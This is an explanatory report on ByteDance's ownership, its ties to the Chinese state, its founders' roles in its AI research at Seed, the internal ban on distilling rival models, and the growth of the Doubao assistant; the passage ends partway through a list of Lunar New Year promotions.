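# ByteDance's leadership and its turn to large-scale AI: Zhang Yiming, Liang Rubo and Doubao

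## Who controls ByteDance, and what hold does the Chinese state have on it?

ByteDance is the Chinese internet company behind the short-video apps Douyin and TikTok. Zhang Yiming, a software engineer, and his former university roommate Liang Rubo founded it with a small team in a four-bedroom apartment in Beijing in March 2012. That August they launched the news app Toutiao, which chose stories for each reader with a recommendation algorithm, a program that uses people's past behaviour to predict what they will want to see next. ByteDance used the same method for video in Douyin, launched in September 2016, and in TikTok, launched for users outside China in 2017. Ye reports in *What do we know about TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance?*, a Reuters factbox of March 2024, that the company is nicknamed "App Factory" and that many observers rank it first in the world for such algorithms. ByteDance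 says on its website that it has more than 150,000 employees in nearly 120 cities.

Since 2023 the company has also built large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them answer questions, write and code. ByteDance's research division, Seed, builds the models, and most people in China who use them do so through the company's AI assistant, Doubao. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and their count roughly measures its size. A token is the unit of text a model takes in and produces, about a word or part of one. Pre-training is the expensive first stage, in which the model learns from raw data, and post-training then shapes it for use.

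ByteDance has no listed shares and publishes no full accounts, so its results mostly reach the public through leaks. The Information's *ByteDance's First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* gives the latest figures, from three people with knowledge of them. Net profit fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion in the first half of 2026, while revenue rose around 30%. Dong Jing (2026), in *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives the reported revenue as about $120 billion, slightly more than Meta's for the same months. For all of 2025, Zhang Weilan (2026) reports revenue of about $200 billion and a net profit of $42 billion, up 27%, in *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming's ascent to Asia's richest reflects China's AI monetization edge*, an article in the state-run Global Times.

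Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026) gives a very different picture of 2025, reporting a fall in net profit of more than 70%, which its headline attributes to AI spending. Li Liang, a vice president at Douyin, publicly replied that the drop came mainly from changes in preferred stock and option costs. That could well be right, because accountants often treat investors' preferred shares as a debt at current value. When a company becomes more valuable, the debt grows and the books show a loss, although no money has left. If so, $42 billion is nearer to what the business earned, but only full accounts would settle it. The revenue figure is easier to test. If overseas sales made up a quarter of the total in 2024, as Dong relays, and then grew by nearly 50% while domestic sales grew by nearly 20%, as Caixin reports from the company's own disclosure, total revenue should have risen by about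 27%, which is close to the leaked figure of 29%.

### From Zhang to Liang

Zhang was ByteDance's chief executive and chairman until 2021. In May of that year he told employees, in a letter that the company published in full, that he would hand over the post of chief executive. He wrote that he had fallen short of his own objectives in new strategic opportunities, organisational management and social responsibility. He thought that chief executives of growing companies tend to become too central, sitting through presentations and approving things, and end up relying on old ideas. He said he had followed machine learning closely before 2017 but had since lost touch, and sometimes struggled to keep up in technical meetings. He also wrote that he lacked some of the skills of an ideal manager and preferred to read, listen to music and daydream. He planned to work beside Liang for six months and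 then turn to long-term strategy, company culture and social responsibility.

The letter contains nothing about the government. Beijing was then cracking down on China's technology companies, but any connection between the crackdown and the letter is an inference from timing.

Liang was the obvious successor. According to Liu in *Meet The Team*, he and Zhang shared a room at Nankai University for four years and later worked together on 99fang, a property-listing site. At ByteDance, Liang finished Zhang's code for new systems, bought and installed servers, and wrote the early recruitment policies. He then headed research and development, followed by the workplace software Lark (Feishu in China) and human resources. Liu describes him as the more technical of the two founders, but Zhang, in his letter, recommended him for his skills in management, organisation and dealing with people.

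Zhang gave up the chairmanship in November. Reuters' *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming steps down as chairman* (2021) relies on one person with direct knowledge, who said Liang would replace him. Qu and Feng, in *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming quits company board, but remains powerful*, also had a single unnamed source, and credit the Chinese outlet LatePost with the news. ByteDance declined to comment, and as a private company it had no duty to announce a change of directors. The exact date on which Liang became chief executive is less clear. Verdict still called him "soon-to-be CEO" that November, and the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP later dated the change to the end of the year, as Zhang had planned.

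Liang Rubo is chairman of ByteDance, though some out-of-date reference works still list Zhang Yiming. ByteDance's website names Liang as "Chairman of the Board" and does not include Zhang in its list of directors. The Information's 2025 organisation chart of ByteDance also shows Liang as chief executive and chair, and Zhang with no executive title or board seat. Another executive who shares the founder's surname, Zhang Lidong, adds to the confusion because he is chairman of ByteDance China. In that separate post, he is in charge of strategy and revenue in the home market and reports to Liang.

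### Votes without an office

Zhang kept his shares when he gave up his posts. Fortune (2024) reported that a TikTok court filing put his stake at 21% and described him as living in Singapore, where Liang has also moved. Zhang holds super-voting shares, which carry more votes each than ordinary shares. The Information states that they give him control of the company, which a 21% stake would not normally do. When he left the board, TechNode (2021) put his share of the vote at more than 50%, but added that nobody outside the company knew whether his departure had changed it.

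Zhang could hold a majority of the votes with about a fifth of the shares if his shares carried extra votes. If each of his shares carried *k* votes and every other share carried one, his part of the vote would be 0.21*k* / (0.21*k* + 0.79), which passes one half once *k* exceeds about 3.8. At ten votes a share, a common ratio among technology companies, he would have about 73%. These figures are only illustrative, because ByteDance's real ratio is not public and other founders or early employees may also hold shares with extra votes.

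The rest of the ownership is less certain. ByteDance names eight "select investors", including the American firms Susquehanna, General Atlantic, KKR and Coatue, and the Vision Fund of Japan's SoftBank. A common breakdown gives investors outside China about 60%, employees 20%, and the founders and Chinese investors together the last 20%. Zhang's 21% alone exceeds that last share, so the percentages are clearly approximate. The China Project acknowledges in *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans*, which drew on databases, Chinese press reports, government submissions and interviews, that outsiders cannot verify the composition.

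The board's five members are Liang, Arthur Dantchik of Susquehanna, William Ford of General Atlantic, Neil Shen, who founded Sequoia Capital's Chinese arm, and the French telecoms entrepreneur Xavier Niel. In 2021 Verdict listed Coatue among the firms on the board; Niel now has the fifth seat. On paper, then, four of the five directors come from outside the management and represent neither Zhang nor his staff. Whoever holds most of the votes in a company can ordinarily replace its directors, unless the articles of association reserve seats or vetoes for particular investors. ByteDance's arrangements with its investors are not public, so it is unclear how much the outside directors limit Zhang.

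The Information's *Zhang Yiming Still Oversees ByteDance, Despite Stepping Back* (2021) reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that Zhang remained as active as ever after resigning, joining executives' virtual meetings and group chats and working on strategy and new business. It also concluded that his retreat had made decision-making at ByteDance more opaque. The description is five years old, but it fits reports that he now spends about half his working time on AI research. Liang runs the company, but Zhang can very probably overrule him.

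### The Cayman parent and its Chinese companies

Zhang and the investors own ByteDance Ltd, a holding company in the Cayman Islands. The company published a chart of the group on its website in March 2023, days before TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, was due to testify in Washington. The chart shows TikTok Ltd as one of seven subsidiaries of the Cayman parent (Fortune, 2023). It also includes Chinese companies that the parent controls by contract but does not own.

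These contracts exist because China restricts foreign investment in internet businesses. The standard solution is the variable interest entity, or VIE:

1. Chinese citizens own the operating company, which holds the licences.
2. The offshore parent sets up a subsidiary of its own inside China.
3. That subsidiary signs contracts with the operating company and its owners. The profits flow out as service fees, and the owners pledge their shares and sign over their votes.

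Zhang was on both sides of ByteDance's arrangement. The Wire China's *Who Really Owns ByteDance* (2020) found in corporate records that he controlled most of the shares of the Chinese-registered company and had also set up the Hong Kong and Cayman companies that took in foreign money. The weak point of any VIE is that foreign shareholders depend on Chinese courts to enforce the contracts and on Chinese regulators to tolerate them. If either stops cooperating, a majority of votes in the Cayman company gives much less control over the business in China.

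The United States has meanwhile reduced ByteDance's control over TikTok's American business. In January 2026 TikTok set up a joint venture to oversee its American operations and data security. ByteDance is the largest single shareholder, with 19.9%, but Americans hold most of the seven board seats, according to *TikTok Sets Up US JV With China's ByteDance Owning Largest Single Stake* (Lv, 2026). Dong notes that ByteDance kept the companies that collect the app's American revenue.

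### What the state holds

In 2021 the China Internet Investment Fund, a state-owned fund with ties to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. The stake came with a board seat, which went to Wu Shugang, an official with a background in government propaganda. Investors call a small holding with disproportionate rights a "golden share". According to press accounts of the subsidiary's articles of association, Wu has one of three board seats and a say over business strategy, mergers, the use of profits, the choice of senior executives and content on the Chinese apps.

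The share is in the subsidiary, though, not the Cayman parent, so it gives the state no vote on the board that Liang chairs and no formal authority over TikTok. In a case study of the share, the corporate data vendor Sayari (2026) links the state's move to a wish to control TikTok's algorithm. It also suggests that the subsidiary may have changed its name from Beijing ByteDance to Beijing Douyin to hide the group's ties to the state, but this is conjecture. China's export rules are stronger evidence of state power over the algorithm. In August 2020 China added personalised recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports, so selling TikTok's algorithm to a foreign buyer requires a licence from Beijing, whether or not the state holds any shares.

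The Communist Party has also had a committee inside ByteDance since 2014, as Chinese law requires of companies with enough party members on their staff. Its secretary as of 2020, Zhang Fuping, was also a vice president and editor-in-chief of the Chinese business, so he oversaw both party work and editorial content. A submission to the Australian Parliament quotes him as wanting ByteDance to "transmit the correct political direction" into every business and product line. No outsider has documented how often the committee changes a product decision.

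Registration matters more in daily practice. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can sway public opinion have had to file them with the Cyberspace Administration, describing how each works and assessing its risks. Rules on generative AI followed in August 2023, the month Doubao came out. A public chatbot now needs a security assessment and a filing before it opens to users, and its answers must uphold "core socialist values". A technical standard of February 2024 set thresholds for sampled tests: at least 90% of a model's answers should be acceptable, and it should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The last requirement stops a developer from passing the test with a model that declines to discuss China at all.

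Officials can also simply give orders. They may concern a single app or the company's purchases, as with Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips.

### Neihan Duanzi and the user-made agents

The best-known order came in April 2018, when the National Radio and Television Administration, the broadcasting regulator, told ByteDance to close Neihan Duanzi permanently. The app, ByteDance's first, let people share jokes, memes and funny videos, and had more than 200 million users. In a public apology, Zhang wrote that the app had been "incommensurate with socialist core values" and blamed himself for weak implementation of Xi Jinping's political thought. He promised to "further deepen cooperation" with the party and to enlarge the company's content review team from 6,000 people to 10,000.

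Zhang may have meant what he wrote in the letter, or he may have written it to keep Toutiao and Douyin open. The text alone doesn't show which. The regulator closed the app three years before the state bought its 1% golden share, and although Zhang was then chief executive, chairman and controlling shareholder, he could not protect it. The state's power to stop a product therefore cannot come from the golden share. The share gives an official a seat inside the company, where they can learn of decisions early and object before there is a product to close.

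The state used the same power over Doubao, but in a more orderly way. Doubao had let users make their own agents, which are chatbot characters with a name, personality and instructions chosen by the user. Many people use such characters for company. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for AI that imitates human personality and engages users emotionally. Under the draft, providers would have to watch for signs of dependence, remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use, bring in a human when a user spoke of suicide, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. Rules on human-like AI followed in July 2026, and Doubao withdrew its user-made agents.

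That sequence strongly suggests that ByteDance was complying with the rule. A plausible reason for withdrawing the whole feature instead of repairing it is that a provider can test a few characters of its own but can hardly vouch for every one its users invent. This time a general rule was enough, and nobody had to single out ByteDance or extract an apology. Regulators in other countries would also recognise the rule's aim of protecting lonely or young users from dependence on a machine, which was hardly true of the aim behind the campaign against vulgar jokes.

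### The company's account and its critics'

ByteDance and TikTok say that the state does not run them. Chew told Congress in 2023 that the Chinese government neither owns nor controls ByteDance. In October 2021 Michael Beckerman, then TikTok's head of public policy for the Americas, testified that TikTok does not share American users' data with that government. According to Qu and Feng, he also told Senator Ted Cruz that TikTok has "no affiliation" with ByteDance. That claim is false as stated, because the company's own chart places TikTok Ltd under the Cayman parent. It is defensible only if Beckerman meant the Chinese subsidiary in which the state owns a share.

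In a September 2020 court filing, the US Department of Justice called Zhang a "mouthpiece" of the Communist Party. Other critics point to ByteDance's party committee, Zhang's 2018 apology and the company's partnership with the Ministry of Public Security on the ministry's public relations.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things, ownership and control. The company is right about ownership, since the state holds 1% of one subsidiary and no known shareholding gives it a majority anywhere. Chew's assurance about control is much weaker, because the government licenses the products, can order them closed and decides whether the VIE contracts hold, so it has little need of shares. The argument for state control is strongest for the Chinese business, including Doubao, where the evidence consists of published rules and the closure of an app. For TikTok abroad, the same argument shows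 that Beijing could put pressure on the parent company, but not what it has asked for. "Mouthpiece" is a prosecutor's description of Zhang, who apologised after his own app was closed.

Zhang and Liang have made no known public statements on how governments should regulate AI or on the dangers of very capable models. In his 2021 letter, Zhang describes machine learning as a subject he wanted to catch up on, and the social projects he lists are education, research into brain disease and the digitising of ancient books. In December 2024 an alliance of Chinese AI companies and research bodies published voluntary safety commitments for developers, including setting up safety teams and testing models for hazards. It is unconfirmed whether ByteDance signed. Several Western developers publish policies stating what they will do if a model gains dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help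 someone make a biological weapon. ByteDance's corporate website links to a code of conduct and a privacy policy but not to a policy of this kind, and none is known from Seed, though one may exist internally. The safety duties that outsiders can read are those the Chinese state has imposed, which deal mostly with content and user protection.

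## Who directs ByteDance's AI research, and what are they aiming for?

ByteDance began work on large language models later than its main rivals, and Liang has admitted this to employees at least twice. In a January 2024 speech, he complained that staff were "not sensitive enough to external changes" and had only started talking about ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in 2023. *ByteDance CEO is mad at his employees for missing the AI wave* (Lim, 2024) takes these remarks from excerpts that ByteDance published on its WeChat account.

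Lv (2025), in *ByteDance’s Slow AI Response Puts Chinese Internet Giant at a Disadvantage*, gives a more detailed version of the admission but dates it later. In Lv's account, Liang told a company-wide meeting on 13 February 2025 that ByteDance's half-yearly technical reviews did not discuss models such as OpenAI's GPT until 2023, whereas the leading AI start-ups had begun work between 2018 and 2021. Lim's article shows that Liang was already making this complaint a year earlier. He may have repeated it in 2025, or Lv may have conflated the two speeches.

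At the 2025 meeting, Liang also discussed a more recent failure. In January the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released R1, a model that works through problems in a long chain of written steps before answering, and within weeks DeepSeek had more users in China than Doubao. Liang pointed out that OpenAI had released a model of this kind the previous September. He said ByteDance had recognised the importance of the change but had moved too slowly. For 2025 he told staff to pursue the upper limits of intelligence and to stop chasing daily users for any one product, including Doubao.

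### From Zhu Wenjia to Wu Yonghui

Zhu Wenjia led Seed in its early days. In February 2025 ByteDance brought in Wu Yonghui, who had spent 17 years at Google and was one of the key researchers in charge of Gemini, Google's family of models. Two employees told The Information that Wu reported directly to Liang, as TikTok's chief executive does. *ByteDance*, a March 2025 organisation chart by Osawa and Huang, lists only 12 executives at that level.

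TechNode, summarising a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian, compares Wu's job to that of a chief scientist. Several heads of algorithms and technology who had reported to Zhu began reporting to Wu. Wu led basic research, Zhu remained in charge of applying the models, and both reported to Liang.

Zhu's job has since become narrower. TMTPost's *张一鸣的「慢」，和整个行业的「快」*, an August 2026 commentary, refers to Wu as the head of Seed. By December Zhu was head of post-training, according to Phoenix Tech's *字节Seed首次系统披露AGI路线* (2026), though Wang (2026), in *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*, describes him more vaguely as a person in charge of work related to post-training. It is not publicly known whether Zhu chose the change.

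Seed is separate from ByteDance's product divisions. Deng Yongyi and Zhang Yuxin (2026) write in *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* that its head has always reported to top management and that its staff have their own incentive scheme, known as "Doubao shares". In early 2025 the division opened a unit for long-term research, Seed Edge, and exempted it from performance reviews and from OKRs, the quarterly "objectives and key results" that many technology companies set their teams. That October, one of its researchers released Ouro, a group of small models that pass information through the same layers several times, which lets them do more computation without more parameters.

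In August 2026 Seed's foundation-model team reportedly created four departments, which TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) names as follows:

- Pretrain Data, whose name points to the material for pre-training.
- Horizon RL. RL is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and "horizon" probably refers to long tasks.
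- Product Posttrain-Work, for business uses and for agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves.
- Product Posttrain-Chat, for conversation with consumers.

If Wu does head Seed, all four come under him. A fifth body sits outside Seed, at the same level in the company. TMTPost's *字节AI，先慢后快？* cites a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr that ByteDance had put more than a thousand data workers into this new department for "AI data and safety". The Chinese word for safety also means security, and the department's work on either is not publicly known.

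The roles of the people below Wu are less certain. The Information reported that Zhou Chang, who came from Alibaba, was overseeing Seed's work on world models, which simulate how objects move and how people interact with their surroundings. Commentators have since described Zhou as leaving and another researcher, Zeng Yan, as rising, but ByteDance is not known to have confirmed either claim.

Management has also tied the rest of the company more closely to Seed. ByteDance previously let its business teams use other companies' coding models, and its programming tool, Trae, at first ran partly on DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code. Seed therefore learned little from how programmers worked with its models. In 2026, several product departments had to switch to Seed's models, a Seed employee said in KrASIA's *ByteDance sets four AI priorities for 2026*.

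### What Zhang decides and what Liang decides

Zhang seems to have moved closer to the research since he resigned. In 2021 he was working on strategy and leading the company's renewable energy efforts, people who knew his work told The Information. By early 2024, a source close to ByteDance named him among the influential people there who had changed their view of AI, according to South China Morning Post's *AI takes priority at TikTok owner ByteDance*. According to more recent reports, he attends regular technical reviews. An estimate that AI research takes up half his working time can't be checked against any public record.

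The most specific account of Zhang's work is The Star's *ByteDance joins AI elite in race to perfect world models* (2026), a Bloomberg story from September. It cites unnamed people who said that Zhang was personally overseeing a model for real-time spatial video. The model would build on Seedance, ByteDance's video generator, and create virtual worlds that respond to the voice and movements of someone wearing a headset from Pico, the group's hardware maker. One of these people gave its speed as 20 frames a second, with a delay of about 0.05 seconds, or one frame. Zhang was coordinating business units across the company and directing computing capacity to the project. ByteDance did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

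Assigning staff and computers across divisions would normally be a chief executive's job, so the two founders' roles overlap. Liang's role is more visible: Seed's leaders report to him, and on 6 August 2026 he presented the company's business strategy to all employees. He said ByteDance should take on only work it can do better than others and concentrate on a few large businesses that support one another. He hoped Doubao would become one of them, as Douyin already is. According to TMTPost's *字节年内二开全员会*, he summed up the AI strategy as believing in AGI and building the models in-house. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

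Zhang has authority over how Seed's researchers may pursue that goal. When they disagreed over a shortcut in 2026, he made the decision. No known report describes a dispute between him and Liang over AI, and they have taken the same position in public and in leaks.

### The refusal to distil

The shortcut was distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning written out, and trains its own model to produce similar text. The stronger model's maker has already done the trial and error behind those answers, so the developer can improve its own model quickly and cheaply.

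Zhang ruled this out at a meeting of all Seed's staff that he held with Wu in July 2026. He told them that building AI takes delayed gratification, "rather than using others' output to achieve short-term leaderboard rankings". The Standard took the quotation from Reuters, which cited The Paper, a state-backed outlet that got it from sources inside ByteDance. Li (2026), in *张一鸣定调后，字节开了一场全员会！*, reports that insiders also told the National Business Daily that Zhang would accept falling behind Seed's main domestic competitors.

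Accounts differ on how strict the rule is. TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026) reports only that Seed "would not rely on" the method, while Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* describes a ban. The Pekingnology newsletter summarises an article by the Chinese journalist Luo Yihang, who cites anonymous sources. According to Luo, researchers may train on the outputs of ByteDance's own models but not on those of other companies' models.

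Luo describes at least three internal debates. The first followed the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, when some researchers proposed adding answers from leading American models to Seed's training data. The second came about a year later, as American laboratories began using a generation of chips that Chinese companies could not buy. The idea had wider support this time, but management refused both times. The third and fiercest debate followed Kimi K3, a model from the much smaller Chinese company Moonshot AI that came close to the best American models. Researchers proposed a compromise in which Seed would distil only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Zhang rejected that too, and Seed then introduced technical checks to trace suspected distillation.

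Accounts differ on why he refused. Drecksler (2026), summarizing a report in The Information in *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming rules out distillation on its AI models*, writes that two employees who were at the July meeting traced the decision to TikTok. They said that training on American models' outputs would bring renewed scrutiny from Washington. Pekingnology quotes The Information's own, more cautious wording, which calls the company's history with the US government "one reason" for the decision.

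Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had accused several Chinese companies of using fake accounts to extract its models' answers. According to The Next Web's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, the largest alleged case was Alibaba's, with 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts. In July the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions. Anthropic had not accused ByteDance, but ByteDance had more to lose than the others because of TikTok.

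Liang rejected this explanation on 6 August, the day after The Information published it. He told employees that the talk of outside pressure was a wild guess, and that the company wanted its researchers to delay gratification and lay the technical foundations for AGI. His denial is weak evidence against the explanation, because a chief executive would be unlikely to tell his whole staff that the company sets its research policy out of fear of Washington.

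Luo's chronology is more persuasive. He dates the restriction to April 2023, when ByteDance began checking how its engineers used GPT and told the model team to keep GPT-generated text out of its training data. The company later sampled its own models' answers and measured how closely they resembled GPT's, partly to catch data workers who had used GPT privately. The Next Web argues that a 2023 policy cannot be a response to sanctions first threatened in 2026.

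That is true of the sanctions, but Washington was already a threat to TikTok in 2023. TikTok's chief executive testified before Congress that March, the month before the checks began. An even simpler possible motive is OpenAI's terms of service. In December 2023 The Verge reported that ByteDance had broken them by using OpenAI's technology to train its own chatbot, and OpenAI suspended the company's account, as Lim relates. If Luo's date is right, the early rule either had gaps or went unenforced for months.

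The rejected compromise is better evidence of Zhang's motives in 2026. Seed could have run an open-weight Chinese model on its own servers, with no fake accounts and, depending on the licence, little legal risk. A company worried only about Washington would have found that attractive. Some doubt remains, because a White House official had accused Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's latest model to train K3, so distilling K3 could have drawn ByteDance indirectly into the same dispute.

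Zhu gave the fullest public explanation in a speech at a ByteDance scholarship ceremony on 3 December 2026. He conceded that distillation is the easiest way to release a strong model within a few months. But he expected its value to fall, because future models will do more of their reasoning in internal numerical form, and the text a rival can collect will become stranger and harder to read. His more important argument was that distilled data makes it hard to judge a team's own work. He said that adding a few trillion tokens of it in post-training improves the model so much that nobody can tell how well the pre-training went.

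Suppose a laboratory tries two pre-training recipes, one clearly better than the other. If it then trains both resulting models on the same excellent answers from a rival, they may end up with similar scores, and the laboratory may unknowingly keep the worse recipe and build its next model on it.

A careful team could partly avoid this problem by testing each model before adding the distilled data, or by training a second copy without it. Zhu cited such a measure when he said that Seed's pre-training loss, a model's error in predicting text, had fallen quickly during the year. But loss only imperfectly predicts a finished model's performance, and training extra copies uses scarce computing power. Zhu's argument is sound but limited, and he runs the stage where the distilled data would enter. He also made it four months after the press had begun to ask about TikTok.

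The research motive was probably the main one in July 2026. Zhang turned down even the least risky form of distillation while smaller Chinese companies were overtaking his own. The Next Web reported that ByteDance's coding model had done worse than Zhipu's and Moonshot's. Refusing also reduced trouble with Washington, which may have mattered more to some executives than to Zhang.

### AGI and the distance to it

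According to Deng and Zhang Yuxin, Zhu's speech was the first in which a manager from Seed explained the division's technical thinking to outsiders. He said AGI could help cure diseases, discover new materials and reveal new physical laws, and that the change might equal or exceed the scientific revolution of the 16th and 17th centuries. As evidence of the pace, he said AI had gone from gold-medal scores in school mathematics olympiads to solving the Riemann hypothesis in little more than a year. Zhang Yiming, Liang and Zhu are not known to have said how ByteDance would recognise AGI if it built one.

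Some of the research already deals with the physical world. Zhu said that ByteDance's openly released program Protenix had beaten AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's predictor of molecular structures, on one benchmark. Another ByteDance system helped the carmaker BYD develop a battery that gains 400 kilometres of range in five minutes of charging. The drug-discovery team now operates as a separate company, Anew Labs, with four potential medicines that have not yet reached human trials. Seed also trains its general model to give robots movement instructions without adding a special component for action.

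ByteDance has not invested in any outside developer of general-purpose models. Zhu explained that it wants to put its limited resources into one very large effort of its own. Liang told the August meeting that Doubao remained competitive and that Seedance was among the world's best video models, but that the leading foreign language models had pulled further ahead. Caixin's *ByteDance Accepts AI Gap, Sticks With In-House Models* (2026) reports the same admission, citing people familiar with the meeting.

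In remarks that leaked in November 2026, Zhang told ByteDance's AI teams that the company could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but would catch up in 2029 or 2030 "at the earliest". He said the most pressing problem was that Seed's models still had too little pre-training data. Yicai's *张一鸣再发声谈字节AI* (2026) repeats this from a report in The Paper, which cited several people with knowledge of the remarks.

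In his speech, Zhu cited an industry guess that the leading laboratories pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, several times what Chinese companies use. Perhaps half or more of that is synthetic, meaning that other models wrote it. Much of what a model writes is too poor or repetitive to learn from, so a laboratory that wants 100 trillion good synthetic tokens may have to generate 1,000 trillion, five times the size of its entire training set, and discard nine in every ten.

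The computing cost follows from a common rule of thumb. A model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it generates, and about six for each token it trains on. If the model that writes the text is the same size as the one that learns from it, the two jobs compare like this:

- Generating 1,000 trillion tokens takes 2 × 1,000 = 2,000 trillion operations per parameter.
- Training on 200 trillion tokens takes 6 × 200 = 1,200 trillion operations per parameter.

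Writing the synthetic half of the data would therefore cost about two-thirds more than the whole training run. A smaller model could write it more cheaply if the quality held up. The ban on distillation bars Seed from using a rival's answers as ready-made data, which makes the shortage that worries Zhang harder to fix. Zhu said Seed is building its own systems to produce data and is legally buying more.

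Seed is also trying to build a much larger model. In August the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that ByteDance was discussing one with more than 5 trillion parameters. By mid-November the Financial Times had reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that a model of up to 10 trillion was already in pre-training. Reuters said it could not immediately verify this in a story carried by Asharq Al-Awsat, *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale*. For comparison, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and industry estimates put Anthropic's Mythos 5 at about 8 trillion, though Anthropic publishes no figure.

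Pre-training usually takes three to six months, and The Next Web's *ByteDance is training a 10-trillion-parameter model to chase the frontier* describes the run as still in its early phase. Pre-training should therefore end between about February and May 2027, with post-training still to follow. The number of parameters alone will not determine how good the model is, because a larger model needs more good text to make use of its size. This matters especially if Zhang is right about the data. Zhu confirmed in December that Seed's next base model would be larger but gave no figure. He said that ByteDance could not be certain of reaching the front, and that it might suffer badly for insisting on its own models if it fell behind.

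## How did Doubao become China's most-used AI assistant, and does it pay?

ByteDance released Doubao, whose name means "bean bun", in August 2023, together with an overseas sister app first called Cici and now Dola. Both belonged to Flow, a product division that ByteDance set up that year alongside Seed. Chinese press reports named Zhu Wenjia, then also head of Seed, as Flow's first business chief, and Hong Dingkun, a vice president of technology, as its head of engineering. Alex Zhu later took over Flow's products. He had co-founded Musical.ly, the video app that ByteDance bought and merged into TikTok. Zhao Qi has since run Doubao, and in July 2026 Zhao's team absorbed the people who build Feishu.

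### Counting the users

Most of Doubao's user numbers are estimates by outside firms. Aicpb.com, a site that ranks AI products, estimated that Doubao had about 60 million monthly active users in November 2024, the most of any chatbot in China. DeepSeek took the lead early in 2025, when QuestMobile, a Beijing firm that measures app use, estimated that DeepSeek had about 194 million monthly users and Doubao had about 116 million.

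Doubao was ahead again by August 2025. QuestMobile's data also suggested that about 40% of the people leaving DeepSeek went to Doubao, according to Sacra's *Doubao Leveraged Douyin to Win*, a short note from a company that researches private firms. Doubao's lead then grew very large. The QuestMobile figures below come from Daily News Digest's *豆包月活3.45亿一家独大！稳居AI应用榜首* (2026) for March 2026 and Phoenix Tech's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026) for June. Alibaba relaunched its assistant as Qwen only in November 2025, so it has no comparable earlier figure.

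| Monthly users, millions | Doubao | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | about 116 | – | about 194 |
| August 2025 | 157 | – | 143 |
| March 2026 | 345 | 166 | 127 |
| June 2026 | 382 | 167 | 130 |

QuestMobile's newest figure for Doubao is 419 million users in September 2026, reported in Guandian New Media's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声* (2026). It comes from a ranking of apps within the Douyin group by "de-duplicated" users, which may not be the same measure as the monthly figures in the table, so the rise since June could be smaller than it looks. Another firm, Xsignal, counted 528 million for June, according to Du Xiaotong and Luo Yidan's *AI App半年考* (2026). Its total is much higher because it also includes people who use Doubao's website. Both firms rank Doubao first.

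Daily user figures are less consistent. KrASIA reports that several sources told 36Kr Doubao had passed 200 million daily users after the Lunar New Year in February 2026, while Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* gives a holiday peak of 145 million. The higher figure probably comes from inside the company and the lower one from an outside estimate.

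People open Doubao often but briefly. In September the average user opened it 72 times and spent 132.5 minutes in it, or less than two minutes a visit. National Business Daily reports that both figures had fallen since June, by 6.1% and 7.8%, while DeepSeek's had risen to 65.9 visits and 136.7 minutes. The withdrawal of user-made agents in July may explain part of the fall, since people who talk to a companion tend to stay longer than people who look something up, but QuestMobile doesn't separate the two kinds of use. Users of Alibaba's Qwen opened it fewer than 20 times a month, so Doubao's lead over Qwen is larger in total visits than in number of users.

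### Why Doubao leads

The usual explanation for Doubao's popularity is Douyin, where ByteDance can promote it at little cost. Douyin has 1.03 billion monthly users, about four in five of China's mobile internet users. Sacra argues that people found Doubao where they already watched and shared videos, and that voice chat and image generation kept them using it.

Distribution alone can't explain Doubao's lead, because the runners-up have it too. Tencent's WeChat is bigger than Douyin, with 1.15 billion monthly users, yet Tencent's assistant, Yuanbao, dropped below 100 million on Xsignal's count in the first half of 2026. Alibaba owns Taobao and has close ties to Alipay, each with more than 950 million monthly users. Promotion may still have been decisive early on, when few people had tried any chatbot. By mid-2026 ByteDance was spending little to attract users to Doubao, according to one of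 36Kr's sources, and its audience was still growing.

Free access explains even less of the difference, since Doubao's main Chinese rivals were also free. It did help ByteDance reach people who would never have paid, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their assistants in mainland China. Voice and ease of use are more promising explanations, because they would appeal to people who find typing difficult or have no particular task in mind. The evidence for them is mostly indirect. People visit Doubao often and briefly, which fits casual use, and those who left DeepSeek for Doubao could have chosen several other free apps. But Doubao was also the best-known alternative, so many might have moved to it whatever its features.

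The Lunar New Year of 2026 offers something closer to an experiment, as three companies spent heavily at the same time:

- Tencent gave away 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) in cash through Yuanbao.
- Alibaba spent 3 billion yuan on free food, shopping and entertainment through Qwen.
- ByteDance made Doubao the exclusive AI partner of state television's Spring Festival Gala, which much of the country watches.

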